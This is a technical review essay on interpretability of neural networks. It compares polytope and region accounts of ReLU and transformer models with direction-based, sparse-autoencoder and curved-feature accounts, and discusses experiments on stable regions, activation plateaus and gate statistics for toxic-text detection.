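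With several units, an input belongs to several regions with different weights. Suppose two units have pre-activations of 1 and −0.5, so they are on with probabilities 0.73 and 0.38. If the units are independent, the pattern (1,0) has weight 0.46, (1,1) has 0.28, (0,0) has 0.17 and (0,1) has 0.10. The layer's output is the average of the four patterns' affine maps, using these weights. This averaging does not extend to a stack of layers, because the next layer receives only the average.

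Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that the units in their model are independent if the weight vectors are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, finding the most probable pattern can mean comparing exponentially many patterns. Adding a penalty that pushed the weight vectors towards right angles raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.3 to 84.0 percent at one learning rate. This is useful for training, but the experiment doesn't test whether networks use soft regions.

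In a wide layer, the weights also spread over a huge number of patterns. If each of 1,000 independent units is 99 percent certain of its state, the most probable pattern has a weight of only 0.00004. A single region then means little, so any useful unit of description has to be a large group of regions. *On polytopes* criticizes regions but considers the soft assignment a potentially useful first step. It expects the uncertainty about which affine map applies to be greatest where the function is most curved.

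### Stable regions

Another approach defines regions by the model's output and ignores the gates. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of the activation space where moving the activation barely changes the output.

They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of each. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with a mixture A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The change in output is

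d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F is the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model converts it into predictions of the next token. They plotted d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output moved steadily in a straight line, the plot would be a straight line of slope 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for three dissimilar pairs of prompts were flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. In one pair, the prompts were sentences about a house, one ending in "was very" and the other in "was in". The difference in score between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. For three similar pairs, such as prompts about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the curves were close to straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts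 probably share one.

The straight curves are weak evidence for a shared region. Dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change, so an output that hardly moves and one that moves far at a steady rate can both give a straight curve. The distances before division would distinguish these two cases. Untrained models also gave nearly straight curves, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as an absence of stable regions.

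#### Size, training and meaning

Janiak and colleagues tested how general the effect is with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts sampled from English books. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They measured sharpness by the steepest slope of each curve, and the median of these slopes rose with model size in both families. Depth could explain part of the rise in OLMo, where the larger model has 32 layers and the smaller has 16, but not any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28.

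The transitions also sharpened during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B show a smooth gradient before training, then distinct areas with edges that sharpen as training continues. In some slices, existing regions appear to split. The steeper median slopes could therefore come from new regions, sharper edges or both.

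Interpolating after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma, and do not explain the exception.

They also suggest that stable regions follow differences in meaning. In their larger sample, however, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs above 10 had different ones. Many of the low-slope pairs had nothing else in common. One consisted of the start of a numbered verse and an unrelated sentence, both ending in "the". After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so these results may reflect that token more than the meaning of the prompt. The hand-picked pairs are also inconclusive, since prompts ending in "call her" and "call him" count as dissimilar,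 while "pages of" and "pages in" count as similar.

#### Are stable regions larger than polytopes?

Janiak and colleagues argue that a stable region contains many polytopes. They counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had different signs at the two ends of an interpolation. Typically hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates differed, although the output usually jumped only once. They call the count a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries crossed, since it covers one layer and misses any gate that switches and then switches back.

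The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge in their discussion, because they did not measure the size or number of stable regions. The count also compares only the two ends of the path, so it does not show where the gates switched. The last layer's input is a residual stream that has passed through nearly the whole model. If that stream stays almost constant on the flat parts and changes suddenly at the jump, most of the last layer's gate switches could happen at the jump too, leaving few of the counted boundaries in the flat parts.

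Recording the gates of every layer at all 50 steps would settle this. Gates in the early layers probably switch more evenly along the path, because their input has passed through fewer layers. If hundreds of them switch while the output stays flat, the conclusion holds, and most individual boundaries matter little to the output.

### What produces the plateaus

The flat parts of the curves are also called activation plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for them because of a theory about superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with one another, so a model that computes with them may need to correct the resulting errors at each step. If it does, small disturbances should have little effect on the output.

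In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found plateaus around activations that GPT-2 produced from text, but not around random control points drawn from the same overall distribution. The model's sensitivity therefore varies across activation space.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a possible mechanism. The researchers added a vector to the residual stream and followed the disturbance through later layers. The disturbed and undisturbed streams became more similar in direction, and the disturbance's component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially. The decay is stronger evidence than the similarity, which could increase simply because later layers add the same large numbers to both streams. Layers can only add to the stream, so to shrink the component they must have added something that opposed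 the disturbance. Part of the disturbance could still survive in other directions.

The correction need not come from gates in the feedforward layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the interpolation and the measurement. Shinkle later commented that attention could also produce them. Attention converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which pushes a weight towards 0 if its score is much lower than the others and towards 1 if it is much higher. With two tokens, as the difference in scores rises steadily from −6 to 6, one token's weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998, with about three quarters of that change in the middle third of the path.

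Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the shape of a plateau's edge in six models. They rotated the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. Some directions came from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For mixtures of two directions, they fitted the edge with

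(s₁/b₁)ᵖ + (s₂/b₂)ᵖ = 1.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions when the plateau ends, and b₁ and b₂ are the sizes needed to end it along each direction alone. If p is 2, the edge is an ellipse and neither direction is special. If p is larger, the model tolerates a mixture of the two better than a disturbance along one.

For directions from matched prompts, p was about 2.3 across the models, compared with about 2 for random directions and principal components. The difference is modest. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture must be about 5 percent larger to end the plateau when p = 2.3 than when p = 2. Still, the difference suggests that the plateau's edges are related to directions that represent features, which would be surprising if the edges were arbitrary. The experiment did not measure gates, so it does not connect the edges to activation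 patterns.

One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, so plateaus occur in at least one Gemma model. Janiak and colleagues do not say which Gemma version they tested, and they interpolated in a straight line between two real activations. Either the model version or the interpolation method could explain why they found an exception.

### An exact linear map for one prompt

Language models lack exact affine regions, but a linear map can reproduce their output for any single prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) starts from the fact that each operation in many of these models has the form A(x) × x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input. The factor is σ(z) for SiLU, one divided by the size of the activations for normalisation, and the set of attention weights for attention. In SwiGLU, Golden freezes the whole SiLU term and keeps v·x as the variable.

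The rest of the calculation is linear once these factors are frozen at their values for one prompt. Standard software can then compute one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final output vector. The relative error, which is essentially rounding error, is below 10⁻¹³ in models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ at a lower numerical precision.

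The frozen map matches the model's output exactly at only one point. For a single SiLU unit at z = 1, the frozen factor and the output are both 0.731. At z = 1.1, the frozen map gives 0.804, but the unit outputs 0.825. The unit's true slope at z = 1 is 0.928, so the frozen map has the wrong slope even there. In a ReLU network, the frozen map has the correct slope throughout a region. Golden therefore calls language models "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear, and warns that the matrices are extremely different a short distance away.

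A matrix that exactly reproduces a model's output at one input is not evidence of a meaningful region, because such a matrix exists for any nonzero input vector and any output vector. Golden's matrices come from the model's own calculation, but the same procedure would work with random weights. The matrices also depend on which factor is frozen. If w·x = 1 and v·x = 2 in a SwiGLU unit, the output of 1.462 can be written as 0.731 times v·x or as 1.462 times w·x, which are two different linear maps.

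Golden cites the maps' structure as evidence that they are informative. A few directions dominate each matrix, and many of the main output directions correspond to words related to the prediction. For a prompt about a bridge out of Marin, a county next to San Francisco, these words include "bridge", "highway" and "only". The method itself produces some of this correspondence, because if one token's matrix has a single dominant direction and supplies most of the output, that direction must be close to the output, and so to the predicted word.

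In a pilot test with only three examples, Golden also moved frozen factors from one prompt to another, which is closer to the gate swap described earlier than freezing alone. He computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to a new prompt and blended the result with the model's normal activations. When Qwen 3 8B then continued a sentence about a painting, it wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. The transfer includes attention weights and magnitudes as well as gates, so it can't isolate what the gates contribute. A matrix with one dominant direction also pushes almost any input along that direction, so adding a fixed "bridge" vector might have had the same effect.

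### Detecting toxic text from gate statistics

Signs can still be useful as data even without exact regions. Balestriero and colleagues used them to detect toxic text. For each feedforward layer, they computed the share of open gates at each token, and the distance from each token's activation to the nearest boundary, which is the smallest value of |w·x|/‖w‖ over the layer's units. They then summarised these over the whole text with seven numbers:

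- the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share of open gates;
- the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distance to the nearest boundary.

A 32-layer model gives 224 numbers per text. The table shows the AUCs, in percent, of classifiers that used these numbers to separate toxic from non-toxic text.

| Model | All layers, linear classifier | First three layers, random forest |
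|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.18 | 94.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.45 | 93.73 |

The best existing detector in the comparison scored 82.08. (The paper reports 95.68 for Llama's first three layers in its text but 94.68 in its table.) In another comparison, where the non-toxic texts included clean Wikipedia comments, the linear classifiers scored only 89.80 and 88.14.

The high scores may partly reflect where the texts came from. The toxic set combined abusive Wikipedia comments with passages from a general text collection into which Balestriero and colleagues had inserted a toxic sentence at a random place. The non-toxic set included the original passages and general-knowledge questions. The same numbers also predicted a text's source almost perfectly, with AUCs above 99 for Llama on most sources. An inserted sentence is out of place whatever its content, and the minimum, maximum and standard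 deviation could reflect the interruption. Inserting harmless sentences into the non-toxic passages would control for the effect of insertion.

*On polytopes* gives a different explanation, based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. According to the post, RLHF resembles memorisation and leaves sharp local bends in the model's function. Toxic texts that this training failed to cover would lie in smoother areas, so a measure of curvature could pick them out. The author predicts that a single number, boundary density, would account for much of the detector's performance, but is unsure whether they understood the method correctly.

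The result for Mistral-7B counts against this explanation. Balestriero and colleagues included that model because it had not gone through RLHF, and its score is nearly as high as Llama's. The post also assumes that the detector separates texts that confuse the model, but the datasets were not selected for that. The numbers could still track curvature that comes from ordinary training on text, which would be a weaker version of the explanation. The distance to the nearest boundary should usually be smaller where boundaries are dense, but the share of open gates has no direct link to curvature.

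An experiment could distinguish between these interpretations by comparing Llama-2-7B before and after RLHF. Both versions would process the same pairs of passages. The two passages in each pair would be identical except for one inserted sentence, which would be toxic in one and harmless in the other but have the same length and source. For each passage, the researchers would compute the seven numbers per layer and measure curvature directly, by how much the slope of the model's output changes when its input vectors move slightly.

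If RLHF produces the signal, the gate statistics should separate the pairs poorly before RLHF and well after it. If they work equally well before and after RLHF but fail among passages with equal curvature, they are measuring curvature from the original training. If they still work among passages with equal curvature, they carry information about toxicity that curvature does not explain.

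## Regions and directions as accounts of what networks represent

Even if gate statistics can detect toxic text, regions are not necessarily the best unit for describing a model. Most interpretability research uses directions. Olah, in *What is a Linear Representation?*, traces this habit to early word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". On this view, a layer's activation is approximately

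h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a unit vector that represents a feature, and sᵢ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given input.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Only the strong version rules out regions as units of meaning.

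### Superposition

Directions became popular because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, a neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when each direction represents only one.

A layer with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more than n features, so some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up interference from others.

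The overlaps between feature directions can be small. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds the condition that few features are active at once, and separates the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions from the assumption that the next layer can read each feature accurately.

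An example with random directions shows why the condition matters. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have an inner product of about 0.016. With 30 features active at strength 1, the interference on an inactive feature is typically about 0.09, and it exceeds 0.5 for about three inactive features in a billion. With 1,000 active features, it is typically 0.49 and exceeds 0.5 for 16 percent of inactive features. A ReLU unit with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block nearly all the interference when 30 features are active, but not when 1,000 are.

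### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features by the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8).

The next layer has one ReLU unit for each feature, with the feature's direction as its weights. The table shows the three units' outputs when one feature is active at strength 1. In the last column, each unit has a bias of −0.6, and multiplying the output by 2.5 restores the original strength.

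| Active feature | No bias | Bias of −0.6, then multiplied by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0.6, 1, 0.28 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | 0, 0.28, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The bias removes all the interference. No linear readout could do this, because a linear function that is zero at d₂ and d₃ is zero everywhere in the plane, including at d₁. Adding a constant would not help if the readout must also be zero when no feature is active. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough.

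The boundary of each unit is the line dᵢ · h = 0.6, which is perpendicular to dᵢ and 0.6 from the origin. The first unit must be on at d₁ and off at d₂, whose component along d₁ is 0.6, so its boundary must cross the d₁ axis at 0.6 or beyond, but before 1. The same limits apply to the second unit, while the third unit's threshold could be as low as 0.28. This kind of superposition therefore requires boundaries between particular features, although each boundary can move within a band without causing interference.

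A ReLU removes negative overlaps without a bias. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, for example, each pair has an inner product of −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. *Math for AI safety* measures interference by adding up the squares of ReLU(dᵢ · dⱼ) over all pairs. The total is zero for this arrangement and 0.88 for the one in the table. For five features in the plane, *Math for AI safety* illustrates a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have an inner product of 0.31, so a bias is needed again to remove the overlap.

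Finding a direction is not evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a successful probe or steering experiment (adding a vector to the activation to change the output) can be evidence of a linear representation even if no features overlap. It also notes that superposition needs only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, because superposition concerns specified linear features.

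### The polytope account of a feature

Thresholds limit the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. In the example, the first unit turns on when the first feature's strength exceeds 0.6, and the second unit, which should stay off, turns on when it exceeds 1. At strength 0.5, neither unit is on. At strength 2, the first unit outputs 3.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

Black and colleagues saw a similar limit in InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden activation from a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They count the resemblance between the two animals in favour of the direction view, but object that this view does not specify the range in which a direction is valid.

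They instead treat a group of neighbouring regions with similar affine maps as one feature. A network can then treat two inputs alike by sending them to neighbouring regions, as long as no single gate between those regions has an unusually large effect.

Combinations of features strengthen the case for regions. If the first and third features in the example are both active, the activation is (0.4, 0.8) and the outputs are 0, 0.7 and 0. The outputs for the two active features are zero, while the output for the second feature, which is absent, is positive. The three boundaries divide the plane into seven regions, one for each on/off pattern of the outputs except (1,0,1). That pattern is impossible because d₂ = 1.2d₁ + d₃, so any activation that exceeds 0.6 along both d₁ and d₃ exceeds 1.32 along d₂, which makes the second output positive too.

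Black and colleagues argue that a complete list of feature directions would still not fully explain a network, because each combination of active features interferes differently. Predicting which gates open may therefore require running the network. They accept that regions would be unnecessary if interference were always negligible on the inputs of interest.

### Regions do not come apart into features

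Black and colleagues have doubts about regions, mainly because they have not been able to use them to describe a network in terms of features that one can understand separately. They also worry that using regions makes directions valid only locally, when they might have been valid everywhere, and that regions add little if networks mostly use linear representations.

A reader of the post asked how regions could help find what photographs of sunny days share and add it to a photograph of a duck. With directions, one would add a "sunny" vector. Sharkey, one of the post's two lead authors, replied that this is one of the main problems to solve before polytopes can be really useful. A small group of regions may have a single meaning at one level of description, such as "duck on a sunny day", but clustering cannot split that meaning into "duck" and "sunny".

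Clustering needs a separate cluster for each combination of features, so 20 features that can each be present or absent require about a million clusters. The direction view needs 20 vectors. Black and colleagues themselves describe clustering as a dictionary of features in which only one entry can be active at a time.

Sharkey suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, where a feature would be a set of gates that tend to open together. If two features involved different units, researchers could understand the network by adding the features up. But he strongly expected features to share units, in which case addition would not always work, and he did not know how to solve this.

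### Nanda's objection and Sharkey's reply

Another commenter under the post questioned whether regions suit transformers at all. The commenter is almost certainly the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. He refers to "my modular addition work", and the LessWrong post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'* names an algorithm for addition modulo 113 after Nanda and Lieberum.

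Nanda pointed out that a transformer rescales the residual stream to roughly a fixed length whenever a layer reads it. This leaves directions unchanged but could move an activation into a different region. The scaling factor depends on every feature present, so it would be hard for a model to control. He asked whether this should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

Sharkey agreed that it might, but replied that a network can have both. He added that if every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are unbounded and essentially become directions. For example, in the arrangement with directions 120 degrees apart, the three boundaries cut the plane into six wedges, and changing an activation's length never moves it out of its wedge. Each wedge still contains a 60-degree range of directions, so it is coarser than a single direction.

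Sharkey also said that the polytope view matters only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain. Nanda answered that the direction view is not a claim that networks are linear. He said that nonlinearities turn meaningful directions in one layer into new meaningful ones in the next, and that the aim is to explain how. He added that even a ReLU network with random weights manipulates polytopes, so the post's claim had to be that polytopes are a more natural way to interpret a network.

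The example with three features fits Nanda's description well. The ReLU layer maps three overlapping directions in a plane to three separate axes. Three weight vectors and a threshold describe this step completely, so listing the seven regions and their affine maps adds no information. But the directions alone, without the threshold, are not enough to predict what happens when the first and third features occur together.

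Nanda's point about random networks is correct, but a similar objection applies to directions, since Heap and colleagues found seemingly interpretable directions in random networks too. The existence of regions or directions is therefore not evidence for either account.

#### What normalisation does to the example

If the layer in the example rescales its activation to length 1 before it reaches the three units, the first feature alone gives the outputs 1, 0 and 0 at any strength, so the range is no longer limited. When the first and third features are active, the rescaled activation is (0.45, 0.89) and the outputs are 0, 0.96 and 0. The layer still fails to detect either active feature and wrongly indicates the second, which is absent. Normalisation therefore resolves the objection about scale but not the one about combinations.

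Even the answer about scale holds only within a single layer. A transformer layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so doubling the stream's length doesn't change the layer's output. But the layer adds that output to the original stream, and the same output changes the direction of a longer stream less. Later layers therefore receive a different direction than they would have without the doubling.

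The literature disagrees about which account normalisation supports. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that normalisation may encourage networks to represent features as directions. It also suggests that normalisation and superposition push several features into one direction, or spread them over curved surfaces, as the number of concepts grows. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, from Conjecture, where Black and colleagues worked, calls both directions and polytopes unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding normalisation.

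Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of versions that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If doubling an activation changes the output, a version that treats the activation and its double as the same is wrong, but a version that counts strength as part of the representation is compatible with the change.

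### Sparse autoencoders also divide the space

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover the directions that superposition packs together. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Vz + c,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The columns of V form a dictionary of directions, and the entries of z, called latents, give their strengths.

This is itself a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it has regions of its own. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write it as one affine map for each set S of active latents:

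x̂ = V Pₛ(Wx + b) + c,

where Pₛ sets every latent outside S to zero. The active set is thus the autoencoder's activation pattern. With ReLU, the output is continuous across boundaries. It jumps there in two common variants: JumpReLU, which passes only values above a positive threshold, and TopK, which keeps the K largest values.

For TopK, the regions have a simple geometry. Let wᵢ be the encoder weights of latent i, treated as a point in the activation space, and let αᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² + 2bᵢ. Then

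‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The first term on the right is the same for all latents, so the K latents with the largest pre-activations correspond to the K points with the smallest adjusted squared distance from x. Dividing the space this way gives a power diagram. If K is 1 and all the αᵢ are equal, each activation belongs to its nearest point, as in k-means clustering.

Budd and colleagues use this geometry to compare three ways of approximating activations. K-means replaces each activation with its cluster's average. The most accurate piecewise affine method gives each region its own average and principal components. When Budd and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 100 points in three clusters in the plane, the autoencoders' error was consistently between the error of k-means and the error of k-means with one principal component per cluster.

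The more accurate method is less interpretable, because the first number in its code can mean unrelated things in different regions. A sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary everywhere. With 16,384 latents and K = 50, there are about 10¹⁴⁶ possible active sets but only 16,384 directions to interpret. Black and colleagues could not get this kind of decomposition from regions, although it works only if a latent means the same thing in every active set.

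Budd and colleagues also separate the partition from the directions during training. The encoder alone determines the regions, and once it is fixed, the best decoder solves a least-squares problem. Alternating between updating the encoder and solving for the decoder worked better than ordinary training when data were scarce, both on MNIST and on activations from Gemma-2-2B. This is an advantage for training autoencoders, but it does not show what the language model represents.

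An autoencoder's boundaries lie where its own latents switch on or off, which may not be where the model's gates switch. Because the autoencoder adds this partition from outside, the partition is not evidence that the model uses regions.

#### Active sets and human concepts

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests how much meaning the active set carries without the strengths. It calls this set the signature of an activation and measures how much two signatures overlap. The overlaps matched human judgements of how concepts relate, but less closely than cosine similarity did, which compares directions. This suggests that discarding the strengths loses some of the meaning.

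The study also made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and recorded which latents switched on or off. The extent of the switching did not match how much the meaning changed for human readers. If each latent stood for one concept and concepts added up, a small change in meaning should affect few latents. The mismatch is evidence against that view of sparse autoencoders, but it does not directly test the polytope account, which concerns the model's own gates.

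Other results have made researchers more cautious about these dictionaries. Budd and colleagues cite work by a Google DeepMind team in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on a practical task. Lee Sharkey, one of the main proponents of regions, has moved to a third kind of unit, which he and his colleagues find by breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activations. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he describes the conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders that led them to this approach.

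### Features with more than one dimension

Some features do not correspond to a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. It also lists features that Walker and colleagues describe by their affinity to centroids, such as digits in MNIST and the token "an" in GPT2-Large.

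The interpretability company Goodfire describes a more complicated case in *a geometric calculator*. A model's addition module represents each number by its positions on several circles, one for each period. To add 6 and 8, it computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10 in parallel and gets 0, 4 and 4. The resulting positions together represent the answer.

Specifying a position on a circle takes two coordinates. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 3 is at 108 degrees and 7 is at 252 degrees. Both have a coordinate of −0.31 along the axis through 0, and they differ only in the other coordinate. So the strength along one axis does not measure how much of the number is present, contrary to the simple direction view.

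Nanda used modular addition as an example of nonlinearities that connect meaningful directions. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* studies all the neurons that belong to one representation together, rather than one by one. It finds that two network designs use equivalent representations, although earlier work had attributed different algorithms to them. The useful unit in this case is the group of neurons, rather than a single neuron, a single direction or a linear region.

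Regions could still describe a circle, since five boundaries through its centre can cut it into ten arcs, one for each digit. The activation pattern would then identify the digit, but would not by itself show that 9 is next to 0 or that adding 1 is a rotation. Adding two angles also involves products such as cos a × cos b, which a ReLU network can only approximate with flat pieces. Many of the boundaries may therefore come from approximating smooth functions, as in the sine example.

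*How to track your tangent space* (2026) combines straight and curved features in one account. An activation is a sum of points, one from each of several shapes that are nearly at right angles to each other. Some shapes are rays, which are ordinary directional features, and others may be circles or more complicated surfaces.

Projecting an activation onto the directions in which small feature changes move it can separate ray features from curved ones. For example, an activation might consist of a ray feature at strength 2 and a point on a circle centred at the origin. Small changes in these features move the activation along the ray or along the circle's tangent. The ray's contribution lies within these directions, while the point on the circle is perpendicular to its tangent, so the projection keeps the ray part and the remainder is the circle part. The method is approximate and is not guaranteed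 to capture every curved feature. If the circle's centre is not at the origin, for instance, some of its contribution can end up in the wrong part.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts overlap so much that many experiments cannot distinguish them. For example, similar inputs should have similar activation patterns under every account, because nearby activations usually have similar directions. The table lists predictions on which the accounts differ.

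| Account | Distinctive prediction | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per feature | Adding a feature's vector has the same kind of effect in every context and at every strength | Steering works for some features, within a range |
| Groups of regions | With the direction fixed, meaning changes where boundaries are dense | Black and colleagues found partial support |
| Sparse dictionary | A small change in meaning switches few latents | *Beyond a Bag of Features* found a mismatch |
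| Curved features | Intermediate values lie along a curve, not on the straight line between two values | Circles for weekdays and for numbers in addition |

The evidence for directions includes interventions as well as decoding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reviews studies in which a single vector predicts sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and moving activations along it changes the model's behaviour. It concludes that the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for language models, but that directions approximate some features well, and that moving along them often has effects that grow steadily over a useful range. Black and colleagues expected such a range, but its existence does not show that region boundaries cause its limits.

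Their own tests were less favourable to regions. Clusters of activation patterns did not clearly improve on directions, and dense boundaries marked at most the inner limit of a direction's range. Stable regions in language models fit the idea that meaning is constant within an area and changes at its edge, but nobody has shown that those edges coincide with changes in the gates.

A commenter proposed a sharper test of whether one direction passes through several regions with different meanings. Researchers would project activations onto a single direction, rather than cluster whole activations, and check whether different intervals along that direction have different meanings. In the three-feature example, a projection of 1 onto d₁ indicates the first feature, while 0.6 indicates the second. Clear intervals in a real network would support the polytope view, but superposition also predicts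 them, as the example shows, so the test would need to check that the intervals end at region boundaries.

Another test would use the affine maps directly. In a ReLU network, adding a small enough vector v to an activation changes the output by exactly Mv, where M is the matrix of the affine map for the region containing the activation. If v has one meaning everywhere, Mv should be similar across regions. If features are groups of regions, Mv should be similar within each group and differ between groups. The difference between groups should also be larger than it is for equally compact groups formed without using the gates. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between regions' matrices, but they formed their clusters using only the Hamming distance between patterns.
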